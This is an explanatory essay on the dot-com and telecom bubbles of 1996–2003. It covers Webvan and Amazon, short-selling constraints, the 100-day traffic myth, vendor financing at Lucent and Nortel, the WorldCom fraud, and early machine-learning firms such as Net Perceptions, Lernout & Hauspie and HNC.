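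Some companies attracted investors just by changing their names, a tactic that others have since tried with AI. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) examined 95 companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than the market's movements would predict, and the gain did not reverse afterwards. Companies that had little to do with the internet gained about as much as those that were heavily involved in it.

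Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, also found that prices and trading rose after companies announced dot-com name changes, but the reaction was significantly larger when a company made other strategic changes at the same time, so investors may have paid some attention to substance. Even so, a new name alone seems unlikely to have made a company's future cash flows so much more valuable.

### Webvan and Amazon

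Webvan, an online grocer that started in the San Francisco area, delivered food in its own vans from large automated warehouses. According to strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, Webvan saw the "last mile" to the customer's door as a great opportunity and wanted to be the first to take it. But groceries have thin profit margins, and driving to people's homes is expensive.

This example uses invented figures to show how the types of cost Webvan faced could produce a loss on a single order. A customer orders groceries for $100, and the grocer pays $75 for them, leaving $25. Packing the order costs $10. A van and driver cost $40 an hour and reach two homes an hour, so delivery costs $20. The grocer loses $5 before paying for the warehouse, which costs $40,000 a day regardless of the number of orders.

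| Orders a day | Left after buying groceries | Packing and delivery | Warehouse | Loss per day | Loss per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 | $45 |
| 4,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $15 |

When orders quadruple, the grocer loses a third more money every day, even though a two-thirds drop in the loss per order looks like progress.

More customers would solve the problem only if they made each order cheaper to handle. If customers lived close enough together for a van to reach four homes an hour, delivery would cost $10 and each order would contribute $5 towards the warehouse. The grocer would then break even at 8,000 orders a day. That requires many customers in one area, but Webvan expanded into other cities, where it again started with few customers, spread far apart. It went bankrupt in July 2001. FreshDirect, a later online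 grocer, worked from a single site in New York and spent time redesigning its supply chain before expanding.

Amazon also grew fast while losing money, about $1.4 billion in 2000 alone. Between December 1999 and autumn 2001, its shares lost more than 90% of their value. But its orders were easier to make profitable. Parcel companies already delivered to every address, so Amazon didn't need its own vans in each city. Customers paid by card when their books shipped, usually well before Amazon had to pay the publishers.

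Amazon was also lucky with its timing. In February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked, it raised €690 million by selling bonds, which would have been much harder a year later. It then cut jobs and other costs, and reported its first quarterly profit, about $5 million, for the last three months of 2001. Its survival is weak evidence for the "get big fast" strategy, since many companies that followed it failed. Amazon's case does show that a share price can fall by more than 90% while the business becomes sounder.

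### Short selling and lock-ups

Ofek and Richardson argue that internet shares stayed overpriced because they were too hard to borrow, which kept sceptics from selling them short and pushing the prices down. A short seller leaves the proceeds of the sale with the lender as a deposit and earns interest on it. When shares are scarce, the lender pays less interest. In February 2000 the average interest rate on these deposits was 4.3% for internet companies and 5.4% for others, and 46% of internet shares were among the hardest tenth of all shares to borrow.

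Option prices support the same conclusion. Traders can combine options and bonds to produce the same payoff as a share. If the share costs more, they can short it, buy the combination and make a safe profit, provided they can borrow the share. After allowing for trading costs, Ofek and Richardson found that shares cost more than the matching combination in 36% of cases for internet companies, against 24% for others.

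In March 2000 institutional investors also held a smaller share of the typical internet company (26%) than of other companies (40%). But some invested heavily in internet companies, which made up 52% of the $222 million of shares that Yale University reported to regulators.

Lock-ups kept even more sceptics out of the market. When a company goes public, it usually sells about a fifth of its shares. The founders, employees and early investors who own the rest agree not to sell for a fixed period, often six months. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and sells 20 million in its IPO. Enthusiasts think each share is worth $50 and want 20 million in total, while everyone else thinks each is worth $20. The enthusiasts can buy all the shares on sale, so the price is $50 and the company appears to be worth $5 billion. When the lock-up ends and insiders offer another 20 million shares, some must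 go to people who think they are worth $20, so the price falls to about $20 even though nobody has changed their mind about what the shares are worth.

Internet shares lost 8.6% relative to the internet index between ten days before their lock-ups ended and ten days after. They also did worse over the next six months than over the six months before. For the period up to February 2000, the two effects together came to 35%. The number of insiders selling rose from less than one per company in the month before expiry to about four in the month after. By summer 2000, lock-ups had ended on almost $300 billion of shares, and Ofek and Richardson think this wave of potential sellers burst the bubble.

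The evidence about individual companies is fairly strong, because their lock-ups ended on different dates and comparing them with the index removes the effect of sector-wide news. The explanation of the crash is more speculative, because there was only one crash and it also followed the disappointing Christmas of 1999 and several interest-rate rises. The longer-term effect also disappeared for lock-ups that ended after the crash. Ofek and Richardson suggest that optimistic investors had lost confidence by then, which is plausible but hard to check.

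### Could rational investors have paid these prices?

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, argue that share prices can rise and crash like this even if every investor is rational. Their earlier work showed that uncertainty about growth makes a share more valuable. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) illustrates this with the dividend formula, for a share that pays $1 a year when investors require a 10% return:

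| Future growth of the dividend | Value of the share |
|---|---|
| 5% for certain | $20.00 |
| 4% or 6%, equally likely | $20.83 |
| 1% or 9%, equally likely | $55.56 |
| 60% chance of 1%, 40% chance of 9% | $46.67 |

Expected growth is 5% in the first three rows, but the values differ because the good outcome adds much more than the bad one takes away. The share is worth $100 if the dividend grows by 9% and $11 if it grows by 1%. In the last row, a modest loss of confidence lowers the price by 16%. The formula exaggerates these effects because it holds growth constant forever, but it shows how uncertainty can produce both high prices and large swings.

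The 2009 model adds an explanation for the crash. A few new companies start using a new technology while the rest of the economy waits. Nobody knows how productive the technology is, so investors learn by watching the new companies. Good results have two opposite effects on their share prices:

- Investors expect higher profits, which raises prices.
- The whole economy becomes more likely to adopt the technology, which makes it a bigger risk for everyone. Investors then require a higher return for holding the shares, which lowers prices.

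The second effect is small at first, because investors can protect themselves by owning other shares while only a few companies use the technology. Once the whole economy depends on it, a disappointment would hurt nearly all their investments. Good news therefore raises prices early in the process but lowers them later.

The mathematics shows how uncertainty changes from a benefit to a cost. In the model, the logarithm of the new companies' price relative to their book value (their accounting value) includes one of these terms:

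- **½ × A² × σ²** if the technology stays small
- **½ × A² × (1 − 2γ) × σ²** if the whole economy adopts it

Here *σ*² is the remaining uncertainty about the technology's productivity, *A* increases with the time left for it to matter, and *γ* measures how much investors dislike risk. Pástor and Veronesi set *γ* at 4, so the multiplier changes from 1 to −7.

Investors in the model cannot foresee the crash, because they don't know which technologies will succeed. In the main simulations, a new technology has about a 2% chance of widespread adoption. Across all 50,000 simulated histories, investors earn the returns they expect. The bubble pattern appears only when researchers look back and select the technologies that succeeded.

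The model fits some features of the Nasdaq well. The index's price fell from 8.5 times book value to 3.2 times in 2.7 years, close to the average fall in a version of the model with fairly fast adoption. The Nasdaq's sensitivity to movements in the rest of the stock market doubled between 1997 and 2002, as the model predicts when a technology becomes a risk to the whole economy. However, Pástor and Veronesi infer that adoption was complete in 2002 partly from the peaks in these same measures, which makes the fit weaker evidence for the model.

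A bigger problem is that in the model, the new companies' shares eventually fall because the technology is succeeding, whereas in early 2000 investors were learning that online shops lost money even when their sales doubled. The model also treats new companies as a single sector, so it cannot explain why eToys was worth more than Toys "R" Us or why a new name raised a company's share price by 74%. It is more useful as a reminder that not every rise and fall in a technology index is irrational than as a full account of the dot-com boom.

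### How many dot-coms survived?

Many internet companies survived the crash, though accounts of it often give the impression that nearly all of them disappeared. Goldfarb and colleagues found that 48% of the 788 companies they studied were still offering their service in 2004, either independently or under a new owner. The companies had all sent proposals to one American venture capital fund, and the study left out those that never had a website with something for sale.

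On average, about 14% of the remaining internet companies closed each year after 1999, which is fairly normal for a young industry. The rate was 15% for American carmakers between 1900 and 1909, and 30% of tyre makers left the business in 1921 alone. So a dot-com supplier's customer had only about even odds of having the same service in 2004, but those odds were much better than a shareholder might have guessed from the Nasdaq.

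Start-ups with venture capital were no more likely to survive than those without. This counts against the "get big fast" strategy, which needed a lot of outside money. Goldfarb and colleagues attribute its popularity to a belief cascade, in which people copy others' decisions and ignore their own information. Suppose five venture capitalists in a row bet on companies that plan to become huge. A sixth has evidence that a small company would do better, but assumes the others had good reasons and makes a large bet too. Later investors see six large bets and become more confident, although the sixth added no new evidence. This can continue until the results come in, which for online shops took until the end of 1999.

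The same model explains why funding collapsed instead of shifting to smaller companies. Venture capitalists share in their funds' profits but not the losses, so outside investors have reason to suspect them of taking too much risk. These investors also struggle to tell a cautious bet from a reckless one. After enough failures, they stop funding internet companies altogether, even though the venture capitalists have by then learned to choose better.

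Goldfarb and colleagues also suggest that the boom produced too few internet companies. A founder who believed in "get big fast" would not enter a market that already had a leader, even if there was room for several small companies. The relatively high survival rate fits this idea, since companies with fewer competitors should last longer, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody can observe how many companies the market could have supported, and a small website may survive for years because it costs almost nothing to run. The sample also counts acquired companies as survivors, although some may have been close to failure.

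### Which technologies attract bubbles

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch ask why some important inventions cause a bubble and others do not. They studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including ones that never set off a boom. This is an improvement on studies that look only at famous bubbles, which cannot show whether the supposed causes were also present when nothing happened. They found four factors that make a bubble more likely:

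- **Uncertainty about how to make money.** People could see that the internet would be important, but not which companies would profit from it.
- **Companies that specialise in the technology.** Investors who wanted to bet on online toy sales could buy eToys, whereas shares in a large conglomerate would have been only a small bet on its new invention.
- **A persuasive story.** Get big fast told investors why losses were acceptable and why they had to act quickly.
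- **Inexperienced investors.** Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in 1990–94 and 40% in 2000. Customers of the online broker E*Trade were over seven times as likely to trade with borrowed money as those of Merrill Lynch, a traditional broker.

Part of this result is circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if it involved a large influx of inexperienced investors and a recognisable story, so every bubble has both by definition. The findings are more informative about why prices boom, because researchers can measure rises and falls in prices without knowing who was buying or why.

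None of the four factors depends on whether the technology eventually succeeds. Goldfarb and Kirsch cite the Radio Corporation of America, the leading American radio company of the 1920s. Its shares cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Radio became a huge industry, but investors who bought at the peak did not recover their money until the 1960s, even counting dividends. By then the company earned most of its money from television.

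## Telecom networks built on supplier loans, 1996 to 2003

Between 1996 and 2001, telecom carriers built long-distance fibre networks for internet traffic that mostly arrived years later. A 1996 law had opened American local telephone markets to new companies, many of which borrowed from their equipment suppliers. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but carriers and investors often justified the construction by saying it doubled every three or four months.

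### Where the 100-day figure came from

The claim had briefly been true. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimated that traffic on the main American long-distance links, known as backbones, rose from 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996. It then roughly doubled each year, reaching 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month by the end of 2000.

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies, that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. In *off-topic*, a discussion on a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) followed the references back and found that the department had cited a paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. But the statements Odlyzko found from O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were mostly about the capacity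 of UUNET's own network. At the end of 2000 O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. At those rates, the share of the network in use would fall by three quarters every year.

Yu (2010), another participant in the discussion, remembered the claim differently. She thought it described UUNET's traffic over a limited period, and that it was unfair to assume anyone had deliberately misled the public. On either account, people had come to apply one company's figure to the whole internet.

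The two growth rates imply very different networks:

| Traffic doubles every | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12.5 times | About 2,000 times |
| Year | 2 times | 8 times |

A company that planned for only a tenth of the growth implied by the 100-day figure would still have built about 25 times as much capacity as it needed after three years.

Simple arithmetic was enough to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had grown that fast from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of America's 150 million internet users would have been receiving about 5 megabits a second, day and night. Most people at the time had dial-up connections about a hundred times slower. A better figure was available only six months after the Commerce Department's report, when Coffman and Odlyzko (1998),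 in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, put growth at about 100% a year. Yet Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecom regulator, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999.

Odlyzko later asked network engineers why nobody had corrected the figure. Those who had worked at large networks since the early 1990s told him they had known it was false, but some did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Executives at one backbone company, Genuity, feared that if they reported slower growth, people would think they were losing customers. The false figure also helped engineers get money for expansion. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded managers at AT&T's internet business to stop telling customers that traffic grew tenfold each year. Many seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold a year and its market share was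 doubling. They had been using their supposed loss of market share to ask for a bigger budget.

These recollections date from about ten years later and cannot show how much less carriers would have built if they had known the true figure. Each carrier also hoped to take customers from the others, so the industry could have built too much even with an accurate forecast.

### How much fibre was in use?

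Newspapers reported in 2001 that companies had laid about 100 million miles of fibre worldwide in two years. Such totals count every strand, so ten miles of cable with 100 strands count as 1,000 miles of fibre. A widely quoted estimate from 2002 was that carriers were using only 2.7% of the fibre strands installed in the United States. These strands were "lit", meaning they had equipment at each end to send and receive light, and the rest were dark fibre.

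The low percentage overstates the waste. Digging a trench costs much more than putting extra strands in it, so a sensible carrier buries more fibre than it needs. On the other hand, a lit strand may carry very little traffic, and better equipment can raise its capacity without new cable.

Utilisation of lit capacity is a separate measure that varies with the time of day. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States to 90 megabits a second, and announced that use in the afternoons was already above 80 megabits. Coffman and Odlyzko found from the daily totals that traffic from the United States had risen by less than a third, and that average weekday utilisation had dropped from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%. A network needs some spare capacity for busy hours. But JANET's announcement, which seemed to confirm that users would fill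 any new capacity at once, gave a poor idea of how fast demand was growing.

The false growth rate also made unused capacity look like a brief problem. A network that is 3% full will fill in about 17 months if traffic doubles every 100 days. If traffic doubles every year, the network will take five years to fill, during which the carrier must pay interest on everything it borrowed.

Even a correct traffic forecast would have been a poor guide to revenue. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that American mobile phones carried only about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, a small fraction of the traffic on internet backbones. Yet mobile companies took in $49 billion that year, because customers would pay a lot for short calls away from home, while revenue from internet connections was below $25 billion.

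### How vendor financing works

In vendor financing, a supplier lends its customers the money to buy its goods. Carmakers and farm machinery manufacturers have long done this. The risk is greater when the customer is a new company that has no profits and plans to repay the loan from future growth.

Suppose a supplier lends a carrier 100, and the carrier uses the loan to buy equipment that cost the supplier 60 to make. The next year the carrier fails, and the supplier recovers nothing.

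| Event | Sales | Profit or loss | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier lends 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Carrier buys the equipment | 100 | +40 | +40 |
| Carrier fails and supplier writes off the loan | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | −60 | −60 |

In the first year, investors see sales of 100 and a profit of 40, although the supplier has 60 less in cash. Reporting the sale this way is legal if the supplier has good reason to expect repayment. After the write-off, the supplier has given away equipment that cost it 60, but the sales of 100 remain in the earlier year's accounts.

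The loss can be larger, because some suppliers lent more than the price of their equipment, sometimes twice as much. If the supplier lends 200 and the carrier spends 100 of it on wages and another company's products, the supplier loses 160 in cash on the same sale.

Financial analysts disagreed about these loans in 2000. Christin Armacost of S.G. Cowen argued that suppliers understood telecom companies better than banks did, and that the lack of large write-offs suggested the lending was mostly successful. Steven Levy of Lehman Brothers doubted that suppliers would do better than professional lenders, and warned that sales won through loans would slow when the money ran out. The lack of write-offs was weak evidence of success because many of the loans were new and the borrowers could still raise money from investors. Circular financing among AI companies has since raised similar questions.

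### Lucent and Nortel

Lucent, the former equipment division of AT&T, was the world's largest telecom equipment company in 1999. Its main North American rival was Canada's Nortel. According to Lucent's *Annual Report 2002*, its commitments to finance customers reached $8.1 billion in September 2000, or 28% of that year's revenue. Nortel's *Form 10-K* for 2001, its annual filing with the US market regulator, gives $5.2 billion for December 2000, after subtracting expected losses. Nortel's loans also covered installation costs and customers' day-to-day expenses.

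Customers had not drawn all of this money when the market turned, and the suppliers cancelled many of the unused commitments. By the end of 2001 they expected to lose about two thirds of what they had already lent:

| | Lucent, September 2001 | Nortel, December 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount drawn by customers | $3.0 billion | $1.35 billion |
| Expected losses | $2.1 billion | $0.89 billion |
| Expected losses as a share of the amount drawn | 70% | 66% |

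Nortel had extended $150 million in credit to NETtel, a small American carrier. According to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*, NETtel filed for bankruptcy in October 2000, and two months later the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million. Lucent's largest losses included those on its loans to Winstar, a carrier that went bankrupt in April 2001.

Suppliers had planned to reduce their risk by selling the loans to banks and other investors. Nortel did so regularly in 1999 and 2000, but far fewer lenders would buy them in 2001, just as its customers started to fail. Lucent helped set up a trust in September 2000 to buy some of its loans. Two years later the trust held about $350 million in loans to five borrowers, all in default. Lucent's insurance subsidiary had taken on the credit risk, although an outside insurer covered losses above $90 million.

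Bad loans were a fairly small part of the damage. Lucent took about $2.6 billion in charges for customer financing over 2001 and 2002, but its losses from continuing operations were $26 billion. Its revenue fell from $28.9 billion in 2000 to $12.3 billion in 2002, which Lucent attributed mainly to large carriers cutting or delaying their spending, and much less to customers' worsening credit. The loans may also have done indirect harm if established carriers expanded to compete with start-ups that suppliers had funded, but this is hard to measure.

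Tens of thousands of employees lost their jobs. The Register (2002) reported that Nortel was cutting its workforce from 95,000 to 45,000. Lucent's workforce fell from 153,000 in 1999 to 29,800 in 2006, the year it merged with the French company Alcatel, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. Part of that fall came from Lucent spinning off whole divisions.

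### WorldCom and Global Crossing

WorldCom, one of the largest American long-distance carriers, had owned UUNET since 1996. It paid other companies to carry calls and data over their networks, and called these payments line costs. WorldCom had signed long leases for capacity because it expected traffic to keep growing quickly, and it had to keep paying when the growth did not come.

At first, managers hid some of these costs by using up reserves, amounts already set aside for expected bills. According to the SEC, the US market regulator, this raised reported pre-tax earnings by $828 million in the third quarter of 2000 and by at least $407 million in the fourth. Senior managers then decided reducing the reserves further would risk discovery. For the next five quarters, they had staff record part of the line costs as capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets.

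Capital expenditure reduces profit gradually. If a carrier spends 100 on a cable that will last ten years, it can deduct 10 from its profit each year. But a fee for using someone else's network this month has no lasting benefit, so the carrier should deduct all of it immediately. By recording 100 in such fees as capital expenditure, WorldCom could deduct about 10 in the first year instead of 100. The same amount of cash still left the company, but investors who looked only at cash from operations would have missed this, since capital expenditure appears elsewhere in the accounts.

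WorldCom moved $3.055 billion of line costs in this way in 2001 and $797 million in the first quarter of 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom* notes that the company recorded another $14.7 billion of line costs for 2001 as ordinary expenses, so about a sixth of the year's total was missing from expenses. This turned a loss into a reported profit. WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries, and the company announced the error in June 2002. In July it filed for bankruptcy, the largest in American history at the time. WorldCom's *Report of Investigation*, which its board published in 2003, blamed pressure from the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, as well as weak financial controls and inadequate audits by Arthur Andersen.

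WorldCom's fraud hid the cost of the company's excess capacity from investors and from competitors, who were trying to match its falsified results. The fraud did not create the excess capacity itself.

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, six months before WorldCom, with $12.4 billion of debt. Founded in 1997, it laid undersea cables and built a network that connected 27 countries, mostly with borrowed money. Competitors built along many of the same routes, so the price of capacity fell while the debt stayed the same. Global Crossing and other carriers, including Qwest, also swapped capacity. For example, two carriers could sell each other $100 worth of capacity, and each could present the deal as $100 of new business although neither had gained any cash.

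### Who bought the networks

In December 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a state-owned investor, paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing. At that price all the new shares were worth about $407 million, or 3% of the old company's debt. Lenders received most of the remaining shares, and the old shareholders received nothing. Level 3, another builder of fibre networks, bought Global Crossing in 2011. WorldCom came out of bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI, with most of its debt gone, and the telephone company Verizon bought it in 2006 for about $8.5 billion.

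By then people were using the networks for online video and for software in distant data centres. Few had predicted this. Coffman and Odlyzko were right about the growth rate, but they thought streaming audio and video were unlikely to dominate internet traffic, and video later did. In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko more accurately predicted that the glut would last a long time and that the "last mile", the connection to each customer, would become the main constraint. Long-distance fibre was of little use for video until homes had fast connections too.

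Later users gained partly because the original investors had lost so much. If a network costs 100 to build and its owners need a return of 10% a year, they must earn 10 a year after running costs. If they go bankrupt and someone buys the network for 5, the new owner needs to earn only 0.5 a year and can charge much lower prices. Internet companies and their customers benefit, but the original investors recover none of their losses from this. An investor who correctly predicted in 1999 that the world would need all this fibre could still have lost everything by buying Global Crossing shares.

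The fibre could sit unused until demand grew because it lasts for decades, much longer than an AI chip stays useful. The electronics attached to it aged faster, and the new owners had to replace much of that equipment as traffic grew.

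## Machine-learning companies in the dot-com crash

Several companies sold machine learning during the dot-com boom, though they usually called it personalisation, data mining or predictive software. Their products learned patterns from data, unlike the expert systems of the 1980s. Net Perceptions sold product recommendations, Lernout & Hauspie sold speech recognition, and HNC Software sold card-fraud detection. Only HNC was financially healthy after the crash, although all three technologies are still in use.

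### Net Perceptions and product recommendations

John Riedl and other University of Minnesota researchers founded Net Perceptions with a former Microsoft executive in 1996. Its software used collaborative filtering, which predicts what a customer will like from the opinions of other customers.

Suppose an online bookshop wants to predict how Ann would rate book D on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Reader | Book A | Book B | Book C | Book D | Average for A to C | Similarity to Ann |
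|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 1 | 3 | ? | 3 | |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | +1 |
| Carla | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Dan | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Similarity here is the correlation between two readers' ratings. It is +1 if their ratings rise and fall together, −1 if they move in opposite directions, and 0 if they are unrelated. Ben rated book D two points above his average, which raises the prediction for Ann. Carla rated it one point below hers, which also raises the prediction, because she tends to dislike what Ann likes. Dan's rating has no effect. The software multiplies each difference by the reader's similarity, adds the results, divides by the total of the similarities (ignoring minus signs), and adds Ann's own average:

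**3 + (1 × 2 + (−1) × (−1)) ÷ 2 = 4.5**

The other three readers gave book D an average of only 2.7, so a list of popular books would not have included it.

Amazon was an early customer of Net Perceptions. The title of Amazon's 1997 press release, *Net Perceptions Transforms World's Largest Bookstore Into a Unique Personalized Shopping Experience*, gives an idea of what Net Perceptions promised. The company went public on 23 April 1999 at $14 a share. Three weeks later the shares cost about $26 and the company was worth $562 million, a valuation that InternetNews' *Net Perceptions Targets Relevance* called "a little frothy". This was 124 times its 1998 revenue, which implies revenue of about $4.5 million.

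Sales grew quickly for another year and then collapsed. The losses below leave out some charges, mainly for acquisitions and restructuring:

| Quarter | Revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 1999 | $6.3 million | $2.7 million |
| January–March 2000 | $9.5 million | $3.6 million |
| October–December 2000 (company forecast) | $6.3–7.3 million | $9.5–11 million |
| January–March 2001 | $3.2 million | $11.9 million |

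Net Perceptions blamed its expected fourth-quarter revenue shortfall on customers who postponed deals, according to InternetNews' *Net Perceptions to Miss Q4 Revenue Estimates* (2000). In early 2001 the company cut 46% of its staff. It lost $11.9 million on revenue of $3.3 million in the first quarter of that year, according to KDnuggets' *Net Perceptions Q1 2001 revenue $3.3 M, loss of $11.9 M* (2001).

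In eWeek's *Riding the Dot-Com Fallout*, from June 2001, company officials said the company had successfully changed its customer base. A year earlier, 75–80% of its business had come from dot-coms, and by then a similar share came from established retailers that also sold through shops or catalogues. The mix changed mostly because the dot-coms had disappeared. If those percentages applied to the first quarter of each year, revenue from dot-coms fell by about 90%, from more than $7 million to less than $1 million, while revenue from other customers rose only from about $2 million to $2.5 million.

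By 2001 Net Perceptions was relying on recommendations for call centres and direct mail, and expected little from the web. In 2004 it sold its patents and licensed some of its source code. That year its board and shareholders also rejected a takeover bid worth little more than the company's liquidation value. Nasdaq delisted its shares. According to Tech Monitor, three former employees bought the rights to support the remaining customers, so some retailers could keep using the software.

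Amazon had meanwhile built its own system, which compared products instead of people. If many customers who bought one book also bought another, the site could show the second to anyone looking at the first. Amazon could work out these links in advance from its purchase records, without asking customers for ratings.

### Lernout & Hauspie and speech recognition

Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian company founded in 1987, sold software for speech recognition, dictation and translation. In June 2000 it bought its American competitor Dragon Systems, which had launched a successful dictation program in 1997, for $580 million in Lernout & Hauspie shares. Dragon's founders, Jim and Janet Baker, owned 51% of Dragon, according to ABI's *Jury Deliberations on Goldman-Dragon Case Could Begin This Week*, so they received shares worth nearly $300 million on paper.

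Much of Lernout & Hauspie's revenue was false. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, from October 2002, describes several schemes that ran from 1996 to 2000. In the first, Lernout & Hauspie recorded its own research as sales. A new company, Dictation Consortium, agreed to pay it to develop software, and Lernout & Hauspie recorded about $27 million of revenue from the deal from 1996 to 1998. It then bought Dictation Consortium for $43 million, before developing any marketable product for it. The SEC considered Dictation Consortium's payments disguised loans. Dictation Consortium and a similar company for translation software provided about a third of Lernout & Hauspie's reported revenue in 1997.

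When this source of revenue ran out, Lernout & Hauspie reported $110 million from "language development companies", most of them registered in Singapore. These companies were supposed to adapt its software to regional languages, but they had few if any employees and never produced a significant product.

The Korean subsidiary then reported about $175 million of sales between September 1999 and June 2000, of which at least $114 million was false. Salespeople signed side agreements that released customers from any definite obligation to pay. Unpaid bills would eventually have made investors suspicious, so the subsidiary made it look as if it had sold them to Korean banks. It secretly left deposits with the banks to cover any bills that customers didn't pay, so it was really borrowing against its own money. Many of these customers had never agreed to pay, unlike the carriers that had borrowed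 from telecom suppliers and later failed.

In the same year, Lernout & Hauspie bought Dictaphone, an American maker of dictation systems. That left the company with more than half of its business in the United States, so it had to report to the SEC in much greater detail, according to BioWorld. On 8 August 2000 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some companies named as Korean customers denied doing any business with Lernout & Hauspie. The SEC was investigating by September, according to CNNfn's *SEC reviews financial reports of Belgian speech tech firm; shares crash* (2000). In November the company discovered that $97.5 million was missing from its Korean bank accounts. It filed for bankruptcy on 29 November, less than six months after buying Dragon. Its shares fell from $72.50 in March to 76 cents at the end of December.

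The Bakers' shares became worthless. They sued Goldman Sachs, which had advised Dragon on the sale, and lost. But Dragon's software still worked. ScanSoft, an American software company, bought it and Lernout & Hauspie's other speech technology in late 2001 for about $40 million, a small fraction of what Dragon alone had supposedly cost. ScanSoft merged with a competitor, Nuance, in 2005 and took its name. Nuance later sold dictation software to hospitals on a large scale, and Microsoft bought it in 2022.

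### HNC Software and card fraud

HNC, founded in San Diego in 1986, spent several years looking for a commercial use for neural networks. In 1992 it launched Falcon, which estimates the probability that a card payment is fraudulent before the bank approves it. By October 2001 HNC's products helped screen 85% of American credit-card transactions, according to CU Times' *Major Vendor Now Bids to Throw Neural Net Over Money Launderers* (2001).

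A $900 purchase may be normal for one customer and very unusual for another, so HNC kept a profile of each cardholder's past transactions and updated it after every payment. The neural network combined the profile with details of the new payment and the merchant.

HNC's annual report for 1998 describes such a network as groups of equations, each with several inputs and one output. Here is an invented example of one equation. Thieves sometimes test a stolen card with a small purchase at a petrol pump and then buy something expensive. Let *p* be 1 if the card paid for petrol in the past hour and 0 otherwise. Let *q* be 1 if the new purchase is at least ten times the customer's usual amount and 0 otherwise.

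**z = 6p + 6q − 9, and output = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))**

| Recent petrol purchase | Unusually large purchase | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −9 | 0.0001 |
| Yes | No | −3 | 0.05 |
| No | Yes | −3 | 0.05 |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 0.95 |

Either event alone is fairly harmless, but together they produce a high score. A real network passes the outputs of many such equations into further equations. The software sets the weights (here, 6 and 9) itself during training. It compares the network's answer with what happened in each past transaction and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. HNC repeated this hundreds or thousands of times over millions of records.

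The bank then had to decide what to do with a high score, and HNC supplied a separate rule engine for this. Falcon also gave reasons for its scores, which helped the bank's analysts decide which cases to pursue.

The value of a fraud-detection model was easy to calculate. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and cost it $200 each. A model that flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the honest ones produces 800 correct alerts and about 5,000 false alarms. If checking an alert costs $5, the bank spends about $29,000 a day on checks and avoids up to $160,000 of losses. The model can therefore be well worth buying even though six out of seven alerts are wrong. When cardholders dispute payments, the bank also learns which fraudulent payments the model missed, and HNC can use this information to train the next version.

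Banks usually paid a monthly fee based on their use of Falcon, under contracts of one to seven years. The fee covered the licence, support, consulting and updated models. HNC told investors in its 1998 report that installation typically took two to six months and that customers recovered the cost of installation and first-year fees in less than a year. Its chief executive, John Mutch, was more candid in a May 2002 talk, which Fair, Isaac (2002) filed with the SEC. He said customers liked the fraud product but complained that it had taken them two years to get it running and optimised. He also said one insurer, Fireman's Fund, had saved $12 for every dollar it spent on HNC's products, though vendors naturally cite their most satisfied customers in such talks.

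About 71% of HNC's revenue in 2001 was recurring, and most of that depended on the number of transactions. People kept using their cards after internet shares crashed. They also kept filing insurance claims, and HNC earned fees for processing them. As its finance chief put it, "somebody needs to slip and fall before we see revenue". Excluding Retek, a retail-software subsidiary that HNC spun off in 2000, HNC's revenue rose from $148 million in 1999 to $195 million in 2000 and $227 million in 2001.

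The growth looks less impressive in detail. HNC's annual report for 2001 shows that newly acquired products brought in about $29 million of extra licence revenue that year, against a total rise of $38 million. Some customers also switched from continuing fees to one-off payments, which raised revenue in 2001 but reduced it in later years. Total revenue was flat in the first half of 2002, according to HNC Software's *Form 10-Q* (2002). Falcon provided only a quarter of revenue in 2001, and software and services for checking medical bills provided nearly as much.

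HNC also reported a loss of $36 million for 2001, but much of this came from writing down the cost of earlier acquisitions. Its operations brought in more cash than they used, and it had about $300 million in cash and investments, half of it borrowed. In August 2002 it merged with Fair, Isaac, the company behind the most widely used American credit score. When announced, the deal valued HNC at about $800 million, or 3.5 times its 2001 revenue. Fair, Isaac, now called FICO, says Falcon protects more than four billion payment cards.

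### What retailers learned from their data

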